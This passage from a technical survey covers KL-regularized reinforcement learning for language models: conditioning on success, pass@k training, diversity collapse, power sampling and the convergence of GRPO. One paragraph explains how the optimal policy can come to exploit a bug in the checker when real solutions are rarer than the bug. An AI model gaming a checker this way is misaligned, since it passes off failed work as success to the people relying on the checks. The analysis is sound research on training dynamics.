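In a small example from Dymetman, the reference policy produces three correct outputs with probabilities of 10, 22 and 18 percent, and two incorrect ones with 25 percent each. The correct outputs have a total probability A of 0.5, so conditioning on success doubles their probabilities to 20, 44 and 36 percent. At a β of 0.2, the tilted policy is already close to this, with 19.9, 43.7 and 35.8 percent.

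*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why the proportions stay the same by splitting the forward KL into three parts. The reverse KL splits in the same way. Let p be the success rate of a policy π, and write π⁺ and π⁻ for its distributions over correct and incorrect outputs:

KL(π‖π_ref) = p log(p/A) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − A) ) + p·KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) + (1 − p)·KL(π⁻‖π_ref⁻)

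The reward depends only on p, so the best policy makes the last two terms zero.

The same argument works with any other distribution in place of the reference policy. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) penalizes divergence from a teacher extrapolated from the model itself, so the limiting policy is that teacher conditioned on success.

The Bayesian reading also becomes exact in this limit. At a positive β, the evidence is an imperfect alarm, like the one in the earlier cat example. Its false-alarm rate is exp(−1/β), or about 0.005 percent when β is 0.1. At zero there are no false alarms, so the evidence is that the output passed the checker. Drawing outputs from the reference policy until one passes gives a sample from this posterior and takes 1/A attempts on average.

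### The cost of success

With the last two terms at zero, the divergence needed to reach a success rate p is

KL = p log(p/A) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − A) )

For p above A, the minimum KL divergence from the reference policy needed for success rate p rises with p until it reaches −log A at certain success. If A is 0.1, this divergence is 1.76 nats at a success rate of 90 percent and 2.30 nats at certain success. If A is 0.5, the values are 0.37 and 0.69 nats.

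No fully correct policy costs less than −log A. If a policy q produces only correct outputs, then π_ref(y) equals A·π_c(y) for each of them, and

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π_c) − log A

The first term on the right is zero only when q is the conditioned policy, so the conditioned policy is the fully correct policy closest to the reference.

The KL penalty rises ever more steeply as the success rate p approaches 1, with no limit on the slope, so for any positive β the optimal policy still fails sometimes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proves this for both the reverse and the forward KL, but the failure rates can differ greatly. When the reference policy's success rate A is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the optimum under the reverse KL fails about once in 54 million attempts, while the optimum under the forward KL fails 4.5 percent of the time. The paper proposes penalizing only changes in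 the relative probabilities of correct outputs, which makes the conditioned policy the exact optimum at every positive β. Compared with the usual reverse KL, this changes the optimum noticeably only when β is large or the prompt is very hard.

Because the ceiling is logarithmic, conditioning on success requires only a modest KL divergence even when success is extremely rare. If the reference policy succeeds once in a billion attempts, the conditioned policy is 20.7 nats away from it, or about 0.02 nats per token over a 1,000-token response. A million samples from the reference policy would almost certainly include no successes. At a β of 0.05, the penalty for certain success would be 1.04, slightly more than the reward of 1, and the optimal policy succeeds 33 percent of the time. At 0.04, the penalty is 0.83 and the optimal policy succeeds 99 percent of the time.

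The KL penalty for a behaviour depends only on how rare it is under the reference policy, not on whether it is good. Suppose that, on a very hard problem, the reference policy finds a real solution once in a trillion attempts and triggers a bug in the checker once in a billion. The conditioned policy then triggers the bug 99.9 percent of the time. Conditioning on success is safest when real solutions are already common. If they made up 10 percent of the reference policy's outputs, the conditioned policy would trigger the bug only about once in a hundred million outputs.

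These facts describe the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Even a million outputs sampled for the hard problem during training would probably include no success to reinforce, unless training on other prompts made success more likely.

### The flat objective at zero

The conditioned policy is the limit as β falls to zero, but setting β to exactly zero does not select it. Without the penalty, every fully correct policy has an objective of 1. The five-output example shows what happens on the way:

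| Policy | KL from reference | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.01 | Objective at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned policy | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Three correct outputs equally often | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Always the first correct output | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 | 1 |

The differences between these policies' scores shrink in proportion to β, but their ranking is the same at every positive β. At β = 0.01, the first two scores differ only in the fourth decimal place, and at β = 0 all the policies tie. Dymetman says the result depends on when one takes the limit. Comparing the policies first and then letting β fall to zero gives a single best policy, while setting β to zero first leaves infinitely many policies tied.

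Training without the KL penalty can therefore approach different fully correct policies, depending on the starting point and the algorithm. In practice, the resulting policy often puts most of its probability on a few answers.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reference policy conditioned on positive feedback is optimal for the unpenalized 0-or-1 reward. Every other policy that always answers correctly is also optimal for this reward.

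### Two distances to the limit

Whether the tilted policy approaches the conditioned policy depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The forward KL has a simple form:

KL(π_c‖π*) = −log p*

When the tilted policy is right 99 percent of the time, KL(π_c‖π*) is about 0.01 nats, and Dymetman proves that it goes to zero as β does. But the reverse KL, KL(π*‖π_c), is infinite at every positive β. It averages log(π*/π_c) over the tilted policy's outputs, some of which are incorrect and have zero probability under the conditioned policy. The reverse KL is therefore infinite whether a policy errs once in a trillion attempts or every time.

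Every language model can err, so its reverse KL to the conditioned policy is infinite. Training can't use this divergence as its objective because every model would get the same score. The same problem appears in the rewards. In the earlier example with readers, the reward was the logarithm of the probability of a favourable verdict. For a checker, the same formula gives log 1 = 0 for a correct output and log 0, or minus infinity, for an incorrect one. Right-or-wrong rewards instead give an incorrect output 0, which makes the objective usable but also lets the optimal policy make errors.

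The forward KL avoids the difficulty, and developers can minimize it by fine-tuning on the reference policy's correct outputs. Luo and colleagues minimize a forward KL too, but they also train on incorrect outputs. They train the model on responses paired with written feedback of every kind, then prompt it for a response that would receive positive feedback.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) makes the conditioned policy an explicit training target and uses a family of divergences that ranges from the forward KL to the reverse KL. All of them except the reverse KL remain finite.

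### Rewarding success in k attempts

Users of a model can often sample several answers and keep one that passes a check, for instance by a proof checker. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. For a policy with success rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the optimal policy when pass@k replaces the expected reward and the KL penalty stays. A small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). This is the number of attempts times the probability that the other k − 1 all fail, since an extra success matters only if no other attempt succeeds. The optimum is therefore a tilted policy with an effective coefficient that differs between prompts:

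β_eff = β / [ k(1 − p*)^(k−1) ]

The right-hand side contains p*, which itself depends on β_eff. Substituting β_eff into the log-odds formula gives an equation for p*:

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β [ log( p*/(1 − p*) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ) ]

As p* rises, the left side falls or stays constant and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution. The table gives the solution for β = 0.1.

| A | Success rate, optimum for k = 1 | Success rate, optimum for k = 4 | β_eff for k = 4 |
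|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9995% | 90.3% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 72% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 96% | 45% | 0.15 |
| one in a million | 2% | 31% | 0.08 |

On easy prompts, the k = 4 optimum barely differs from the reference policy, because at least one of four attempts would almost always succeed anyway. On the hardest prompt, the k = 4 optimum succeeds far more often than the k = 1 optimum.

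Matrenok and colleagues describe this as redirecting pressure towards hard problems. At a fixed β, however, the pressure is stronger than in ordinary training only where p* is below 37 percent (in this example, where A is below about one in 37,000), and it is weaker everywhere else. When A is 0.001, the k = 1 optimum succeeds within four attempts almost 100 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the k = 4 optimum. But it diverges from the reference policy by 6.4 nats, compared with 2.4 for the k = 4 optimum. The pass@k objective reduces divergence where additional success is worth little, and a developer who wants more pressure on moderately hard prompts must also lower β.

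Pass@k depends on the policy only through p, so the optimum under the new objective still keeps the correct outputs in their reference proportions and doesn't favour a wider variety of correct answers to a given prompt. Any extra variety on an easy prompt comes from producing more incorrect outputs. The benefit comes from changing how success is distributed across prompts.

The same idea extends to graded rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, when the objective is the best score among k attempts. An increase in one output's score is then weighted by the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all score no higher. This weighting defines a transformed reward, and ordinary KL-regularized training on that reward has the same optimum.

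### Training for several attempts

The optimum is still a tilted policy, so developers can reach it with existing algorithms by changing β for each prompt or multiplying the reward by β/β_eff. Matrenok and colleagues estimate A for each prompt from 30 reference outputs before training. The estimation took about half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run.

Thirty outputs give only a rough estimate of the success rate on hard prompts. If the true rate is 1 percent, all 30 fail 74 percent of the time, and the method then treats the prompt as one the model never solves. The difference between rarely and never solving a prompt matters at the small coefficients used in the experiments. With k = 4 and β = 0.0005, one of the β values that Matrenok and colleagues tried, a prompt solved once in 30 attempts has a reward multiplier of about 0.003, while a prompt never solved has a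 multiplier of 4.

They trained two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the MATH problems and tested them on AIME 2026, a harder competition held after both models were released. The gains from ordinary training (k = 1) shrank as the models got more attempts at test time. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually gave a smaller gain on a single attempt but overtook ordinary training when the models had many attempts. The pattern appeared whether they changed the reward or β in DPO. It also appeared with graded rewards on programming problems, including in GRPO runs without a KL penalty, which the theory doesn't cover.

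They also compared their method with PKPO, an algorithm designed for pass@k that needs at least k new outputs per prompt at each step, while theirs needs one. On the hardest MATH problems, with both methods trained for k = 4, pass@4 for OLMo rose from 63.2 percent to 84.4 with their method and 83.9 with PKPO. For Qwen it rose from 54.3 percent to 78.6 with their method and 78.7 with PKPO. This close agreement supports the derivation, because a single output can't show whether other attempts would have failed, so the information about difficulty had to come from the estimates of A.

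Kruszewski and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs. After a different method of pass@k training, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts, but its single-attempt success was largely unchanged.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training for pass@k can lower single-attempt success. For any one prompt, the same direction of parameter change raises both. But the pass@k objective weights each prompt by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's single-attempt success rate on that prompt. With k = 4, a prompt that the model solves 10 percent of the time has 729 times the weight of one that it solves 90 percent of the time. An update that helps the hard prompt and harms the easy one can therefore raise average pass@4 while lowering average single-attempt success. The exact optimum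 has no such conflict because it treats each prompt separately.

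## Why diversity falls in training

With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy succeeds more often than the reference policy on every prompt and keeps the same mix of correct answers. In practice, trained models usually find the right answer more often on the first attempt, but their correct answers often become more alike. They may also fail, even with hundreds of attempts, on problems that the original model could solve.

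### More first-attempt successes, fewer solvable problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models included Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

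One run shows how the gap developed. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
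| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of about 58 problems. The two metrics can move in opposite directions because pass@256 gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. The early differences at k = 256 were small. In a comparison of six algorithms that includes the 150-step model, three still scored slightly above the base model on the new problems.

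With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems.

Their standard may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions they display as correct reasoning adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The base models' lead on hard mathematics may therefore be somewhat overstated. But the same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

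Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a base model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. The trained model's solutions to two sampled problems were also highly probable under the base model. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

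Other work reports gains at large k. ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, trained a small model for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. The trained model reportedly solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the teacher supplies new reasoning patterns, the result is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from its own attempts.

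In theory, a tilted policy can solve problems that its base model doesn't solve in 256 attempts. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, its pass@256 is 0.03 percent, but with β at 0.04 the optimal policy would solve the problem almost every time. This would look like a new ability when measured by pass@256, even though the optimal policy only reweights texts that the reference policy could already produce.

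### A crossover that the optimum rules out

The optimal policy succeeds at least as often as the reference policy on every training prompt, so its pass@k is at least as high for every k. This also holds when β is zero, because every optimal policy then always succeeds.

The run in the table had no KL penalty, and its pass@256 fell on the training problems themselves, so training missed the optimum. The pass@1 of 42.5 percent already shows that most attempts failed, but the fall in pass@256 also shows that success on some problems had become rarer than before training.

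Yue and colleagues trained the model at a sampling temperature of 1 but generally tested it at 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier. They also excluded the least likely tokens. Both settings can suppress rare solutions, and may do so more in the trained model, whose probabilities are already more concentrated. In a separate test, they raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. This improved its results slightly, but the base model still did better at large k, so the test settings probably don't explain the whole loss.

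The formula doesn't predict how the trained model behaves on new problems, because the training objective includes no reward for them. That behaviour depends on how the model generalizes. Most of the published crossovers, including those on AIME and Minerva, were measured on new problems, so they show a drawback of training but don't show that training missed its optimum.

A policy can lose variety among its correct answers without a fall in pass@k. If it always writes the same correct solution to a problem, its pass@k on that problem is 100 percent. Pass@256 falls only if the policy becomes less likely to solve some problems. Researchers call both the loss of variety and the fall in pass@k "diversity collapse", but an explanation of one need not explain the other.

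Training to maximize expected reward does little to preserve rare successes. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, losing that ability lowers expected reward on that problem by only 0.01, but it lowers pass@256 from 92 percent to zero. With eight samples per problem, as in these runs, all eight fail 92 percent of the time, so there is usually no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights.

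### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If training mostly concentrates probability on solutions that the base model already favours, sampling differently from the base model might have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without training or a checker. They sampled from the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability of each whole text to a power, usually the fourth, and rescales the results to sum to one.

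The power distribution is itself a tilted policy, since

π_ref(y)⁴ = π_ref(y) · exp( 3 log π_ref(y) )

This is the optimal policy when the reward is log π_ref(y) and β is 1/3. In effect, the base model's log-probability replaces the checker as the source of reward.

Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately, whereas the power distribution sharpens the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model writes "ab" with probability 0.4, "ba" with 0.3 and "bb" with 0.3. At a temperature of 1/4, it starts with "b" 84 percent of the time, because "b" is the more likely first token. Samples from the power distribution with exponent 4 start with "a" 61 percent of the time, because "ab" is the most likely whole text.

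Nobody can compute the power distribution's normalizing constant for a real model, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It then accepts or rejects the rewrite based on the probabilities of the old and new versions. It does this ten times before starting the next block, so it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

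The result was compared with GRPO training on MATH problems. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
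| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87 percent of GRPO's improvement, and low-temperature sampling achieved 67 percent. In this comparison, then, sampling the same model differently produces much of the improvement that looks like learning. The largest lead over GRPO that Karan and Du report, almost 60 points on HumanEval for Phi-3.5-mini, is less informative because training on mathematics had reduced that model's score from 21 to 13 percent.

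Power sampling also avoided the crossover on MATH500. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1, and higher than the base model's until the two met at large k.

Sharpening, unlike a tilt towards correct answers, can make success less likely. If a model gives one wrong text a probability of 60 percent and one correct text 40 percent, raising both to the fourth power and renormalizing reduces the success rate from 40 to 16 percent. Sharpening therefore helps only where the texts the model finds likely tend to be correct.

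*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found much weaker results for power sampling on harder problems. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0 percent with either power sampling or ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and 11.1 percent when it always chose the most likely next token. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12 to 22 percent, and the share that ended in repetition from 7 to 13 percent. Repetitive text can be very probable under a language model, so favouring probable text may encourage it.

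Some of the failures may come from the approximate sampler, since ten rewrites per block may be too few for long solutions. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) starts its rewrites at positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, because important choices are more likely to occur there. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also focuses its rewrites on uncertain passages.

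### A concentrated target

GX-Chen and colleagues offer one explanation for the loss of variety. They argue that the optimal policy itself often has little variety, so even perfect training would produce a model whose outputs vary little.

Their argument uses the ratio between two outputs' probabilities under the tilted policy. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy but one has a reward 0.1 higher, that output becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other at a β of 0.001, which they describe as common. When the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same as under the reference policy at every β, so a rare correct answer remains rare relative to more common correct answers.

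They propose a change to the reward, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good output and takes as its anchor z the good output that the reference policy makes most likely. The reward of every good output y becomes

r̄(y) = r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

Other outputs keep their rewards. In the tilted policy, the added term cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good outputs become equally likely. The three correct outputs in the earlier example have reference probabilities of 10, 22 and 18 percent. With β = 0.1, their rewards become 1.079, 1 and 1.020, and each then has a third of the total probability of success.

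If a training run reached this target on long texts, the model would mostly produce rambling solutions. A checker that tests only the final answer accepts rambling solutions as well as sensible ones, and the target makes them all equally likely even though vastly more of them ramble. Entropy bonuses cause the same problem. In practice, the algorithm picks its anchor from a batch of samples and adjusts rewards only for texts that the model produces, so it may stay far from this target.

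GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model was more likely to produce. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

The collapsed runs don't show that reaching the optimal policy causes collapse. The two answers have equal rewards, so the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio between them for every random seed. A run that ends up producing only 2s, the answer the base model gives less often, has missed that policy. So has a run that produces only 1s, unless the base model almost never produced a 2. MARA may have helped because it changes the optimal policy to an even split, so a run has to drift further before one answer disappears.

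The other experiments showed smaller effects. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to creative questions. The base model and GRPO both averaged 4.0, while two versions of MARA averaged 4.1 and 4.6. GRPO had caused little loss of diversity for MARA to correct, but MARA also scored better on a reward model not used in its training. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found on average between 4 and 12 percent more distinct high-scoring molecules than the existing method. Broader measures of chemical diversity did not clearly improve.

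*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of diversity to the objective, but specifically to maximizing expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting that effect. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and can be used only to keep the policy near the reference policy.

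### A diverse target that the model cannot match

Dymetman and Kruszewski and colleagues start from the same formula but consider the target policy it gives to be diverse. When rewards are binary and β is small, the tilted policy is close to the original policy conditioned on correctness, which keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions. They attribute the loss of diversity to using the reverse KL with models that can't represent this target.

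Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking, which means it favours policies that concentrate on part of the target, and the forward KL as mass-covering. This is true when, for example, the target produces "aa" and "bb" half the time each but the model must choose its two tokens independently. Always writing "aa" gives a reverse KL of 0.69, while any policy that sometimes writes "ab" or "ba" has an infinite reverse KL. The forward KL is lowest when the model chooses each token uniformly at random, which covers both correct texts but produces a wrong one half the time.

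If the second token could depend on the first, the model could match the target exactly, and both divergences would be zero. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point by fitting distributions to a target with several peaks. A single bell curve behaved as textbooks describe, but a flexible distribution approached the target under either divergence. Minimizing the reverse KL therefore favors narrow policies when the model's available alternatives put too much probability on outputs that the target avoids, not in general.

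Dymetman shows how a small β strengthens this preference. In the earlier example with three correct outputs, one policy is right 93 percent of the time and has the conditioned policy's mix of correct answers. Another is right 98 percent of the time but gives a single output 88 percent of its probability. Below a β of about 0.064, the narrower policy scores higher on the objective. The conditioned policy would score higher than both, but a restricted model may be unable to achieve both accuracy and variety.

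To match the conditioned policy, a language model must weight every token by the probability that the reference policy will eventually succeed after it, which can be as hard as solving the problem in advance. Dymetman cites proofs that no standard language model can match the conditioned policy for some simple checkers. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier, since the model only has to give each token in that answer a high probability.

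### The 27-sequence experiment

Dymetman illustrates the argument with an example small enough for exact calculation. Each sequence has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27. The reference policy generates a correct sequence about 35 percent of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token's probability depends only on the previous token, so the last token can't depend directly on the first.

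| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The conditioned policy has an entropy of about 2.0. As β fell, the bigram model became almost perfectly accurate but lost nearly all its variety. Minimizing the forward KL from the conditioned policy kept the variety but gave a model that was right only 39 percent of the time, barely more often than the reference policy. A bigram model cannot be both accurate and as varied as the conditioned policy, so neither divergence gave a good policy.

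The restriction explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model that is always correct can still produce three correct sequences, for instance by copying the first token twice to write 000, 111 or 222. Dividing its probability among these in their reference proportions would be just as accurate as always writing 000 and would diverge less from the reference policy, so it would score higher at every positive β. The restriction prevents a fully accurate model from producing six of the nine correct sequences, but the loss of two more means that training missed the best available policy.

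Another of Dymetman's experiments supports this reading. A larger model that could represent the target exactly also collapsed when β was small and training began at the reference policy. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β largely prevented the collapse. The target, the divergence and the kind of model were the same, so the difference came from the path training took.

### Proofs in Lean

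Kruszewski and colleagues tested the effect of the divergence with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 new ones. Their method adjusts the reward of each correct proof according to how its current probability compares with its probability under the conditioned policy. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the size of the adjustment, where 0 gives the forward KL and values near 1 approach the reverse KL.

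Suppose the model produces a correct proof at a tenth of its target probability. At a setting of 0.25, this proof has 5.6 times the weight of a proof produced at its target probability. At 0.999, the two weights are almost equal, as they would be with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Low settings therefore push the model to produce more of the correct proofs that it generates too rarely.

GRPO had a much higher pass@1 than the original model, but the original model had overtaken it by k = 16. The new method at 0.999 gave results similar to GRPO's. At 0.25, it had the highest pass@256 of all the methods tested and still improved on the original model's pass@1, though by less than GRPO.

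GRPO made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but others became unsolvable within 256 attempts. At a setting of 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. On one problem, GRPO produced the same proof in all 16 samples. Models that used a wider variety of lemmas tended to have a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

These results show that the choice of training objective affects the trade-off, but they don't isolate the reverse KL as the cause of the losses. The main GRPO run had β at zero, so it maximized expected reward alone and had no tilted policy as its target. A GRPO run with β at 0.1 did have a tilted policy as its target, and it raised pass@1 without substantially reducing pass@256. One would expect a substantial reduction if minimizing the reverse KL were harmful in itself.

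At that β, the optimal policy would almost always solve a training problem that the base model solves 10 percent of the time, so this run was probably still far from the optimum. The penalty may have helped mainly by making the policy change more slowly. Yue and colleagues found no such benefit at a β of 0.001, where pass@1 was similar to that of GRPO without a penalty but pass@128 was much lower. A penalty this small barely changes the optimum for right-or-wrong rewards, so the lower pass@128 was probably due to how training proceeded.

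### Telling the explanations apart

Both groups treat training as an attempt to match the tilted policy, and both predict that equal rewards will leave rare correct answers rare. They disagree partly about what counts as diverse. If a base model gives two correct answers 94 and 6 percent of the time and the trained model keeps that ratio, it has lost no diversity by Kruszewski and colleagues' standard. GX-Chen and colleagues want both answers to be likely, so they would still consider the trained model collapsed.

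They also emphasize different rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that the target can be extremely narrow with a learned reward model and a very small β. With a checker, the target is only as narrow as the reference policy's distribution over correct answers.

To test directly whether the target or the training process reduces diversity, researchers could use training prompts that the reference policy solves fairly often. The reference policy's correct answers are samples from the conditioned policy, so researchers could compare them with the trained model's correct answers. If both sets had equally little variety, the target would explain it. If the trained model's answers were much less varied, something in training would have to explain the difference. The task with the numbers 1 and 2 comes close to this test, and its collapsed runs suggest that the cause lies in training.

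Separating the effects of a restricted model from those of poor optimization is harder. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting with a mass-covering divergence and gradually moving towards the reverse KL. If the final model kept more variety than one trained near the reverse KL throughout, the path of training would matter. If the two ended up alike, that would suggest that the best policy available to the model is narrow. Repeating the comparison with larger models would also help, since a limit on what a model can represent should matter less as the model grows.

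MARA changes the target, while the method of Kruszewski and colleagues changes the divergence. Their success doesn't establish that the original target or divergence caused the loss of diversity, because either method could preserve diversity by counteracting a fault in the training algorithm.

None of this explains why pass@256 fell on the training problems of Yue and colleagues, because the tilted policy would have raised it, no matter how little its correct answers varied. A limit on what the network can represent is also an unlikely cause, because a network with 7 billion parameters could memorize one correct answer to each of 2,000 problems, which would be enough for a pass@256 of 100 percent. The more likely cause is the training process, which reinforces the correct answers it happens to sample and can lose the others.

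## What training algorithms converge to, with and without the penalty

A training run samples outputs, scores them and adjusts the network's weights slightly, hundreds or thousands of times, without ever computing the tilted policy. The two best-known algorithms, PPO and GRPO, both depart from the KL-regularized objective, and GRPO has a different optimum as a result. Many developers have also set β to zero, so there is no tilted policy to converge to.

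### How PPO and GRPO update a policy

Both algorithms estimate the gradient of expected reward from the policy's own samples, by averaging

advantage × gradient of log π(y|x)

The advantage is an output's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. Training makes outputs with rewards above the baseline more probable and those with rewards below it less probable. The update averages the advantage times ∇ log π over sampled outputs. Subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from each reward before computing the advantage makes this average an estimate of the gradient of the KL-regularized objective.

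PPO (2017) trains a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline. It makes several updates with each batch of samples and uses clipping to limit how far they go. With a limit of 0.2, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token in a good output once it has risen by 20 percent since the batch was sampled, and stops pushing down the probability of a token in a bad output once it has fallen by 20 percent.

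GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its R1 reasoning model, has no critic. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Multiplying every reward by ten no longer changes the advantages, so β is no longer an amount of reward per nat. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the gap between right and wrong. It widens the gap much more on very easy and very hard prompts. At a success rate of 10 percent, a correct output has an advantage of 3 and an incorrect one −0.33, while at 90 percent the values are 0.33 and −3.

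### The fixed points of GRPO

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculates where this normalization leads. The analysis ignores clipping, uses the exact reverse KL as the penalty, and assumes that each iteration finds the best policy for the advantages computed from the previous one. That policy is a tilted policy, but with a reward gap of 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of 1. If pₙ is the success rate after n iterations and A is the base success rate, then

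log-odds of pₙ₊₁ = log-odds of A + 1 / ( β √( pₙ(1 − pₙ) ) )

A tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero.

If A = 0.1 and β = 1, the log-odds of A are −2.20. At the start p is also 0.1, so the root is 0.3 and the last term is 3.33. The new log-odds are 1.14, which is a success rate of 76 percent. At that rate the last term is 2.33, so the next iteration lowers the success rate to 53 percent. The following iteration lowers it to 45 percent, where it stays. The tilted policy for the same β succeeds 23 percent of the time. Correct outputs keep their reference proportions relative to one another throughout, because the advantage depends only on whether an output is correct.

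Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above A, but there can be more than one. This example has another at almost 100 percent, and once the success rate passes about 97 percent, further iterations converge to it. When β is below about 0.70, the fixed point near 100 percent is the only one. At the coefficients developers normally use, a single exact iteration would make success on this prompt almost certain. A large β can prevent convergence. With β = 5 and A = 0.001, the success rate rises to 35 percent, falls to 0.15 percent, rises to 14 percent and falls again.

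Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. Average success on new questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. Success rates on individual questions moved towards their predicted fixed points, some oscillating on the way, until the average gap stopped shrinking. At that β, however, the formula puts the fixed point near 100 percent for any question the reference policy solves more than about twice in a billion attempts. The run therefore supports the predicted direction of change much better than the predicted endpoint.

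### Estimating the penalty

Training code can't compute the KL divergence over all possible texts, so it estimates it from samples. Two estimators are common:

K1 = log( π/π_ref )

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log( π_ref/π )

The K1 and K3 estimators both equal the reverse KL when averaged over the policy's outputs, and K3 is usually less noisy. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct estimate of the divergence can still give a wrong gradient.

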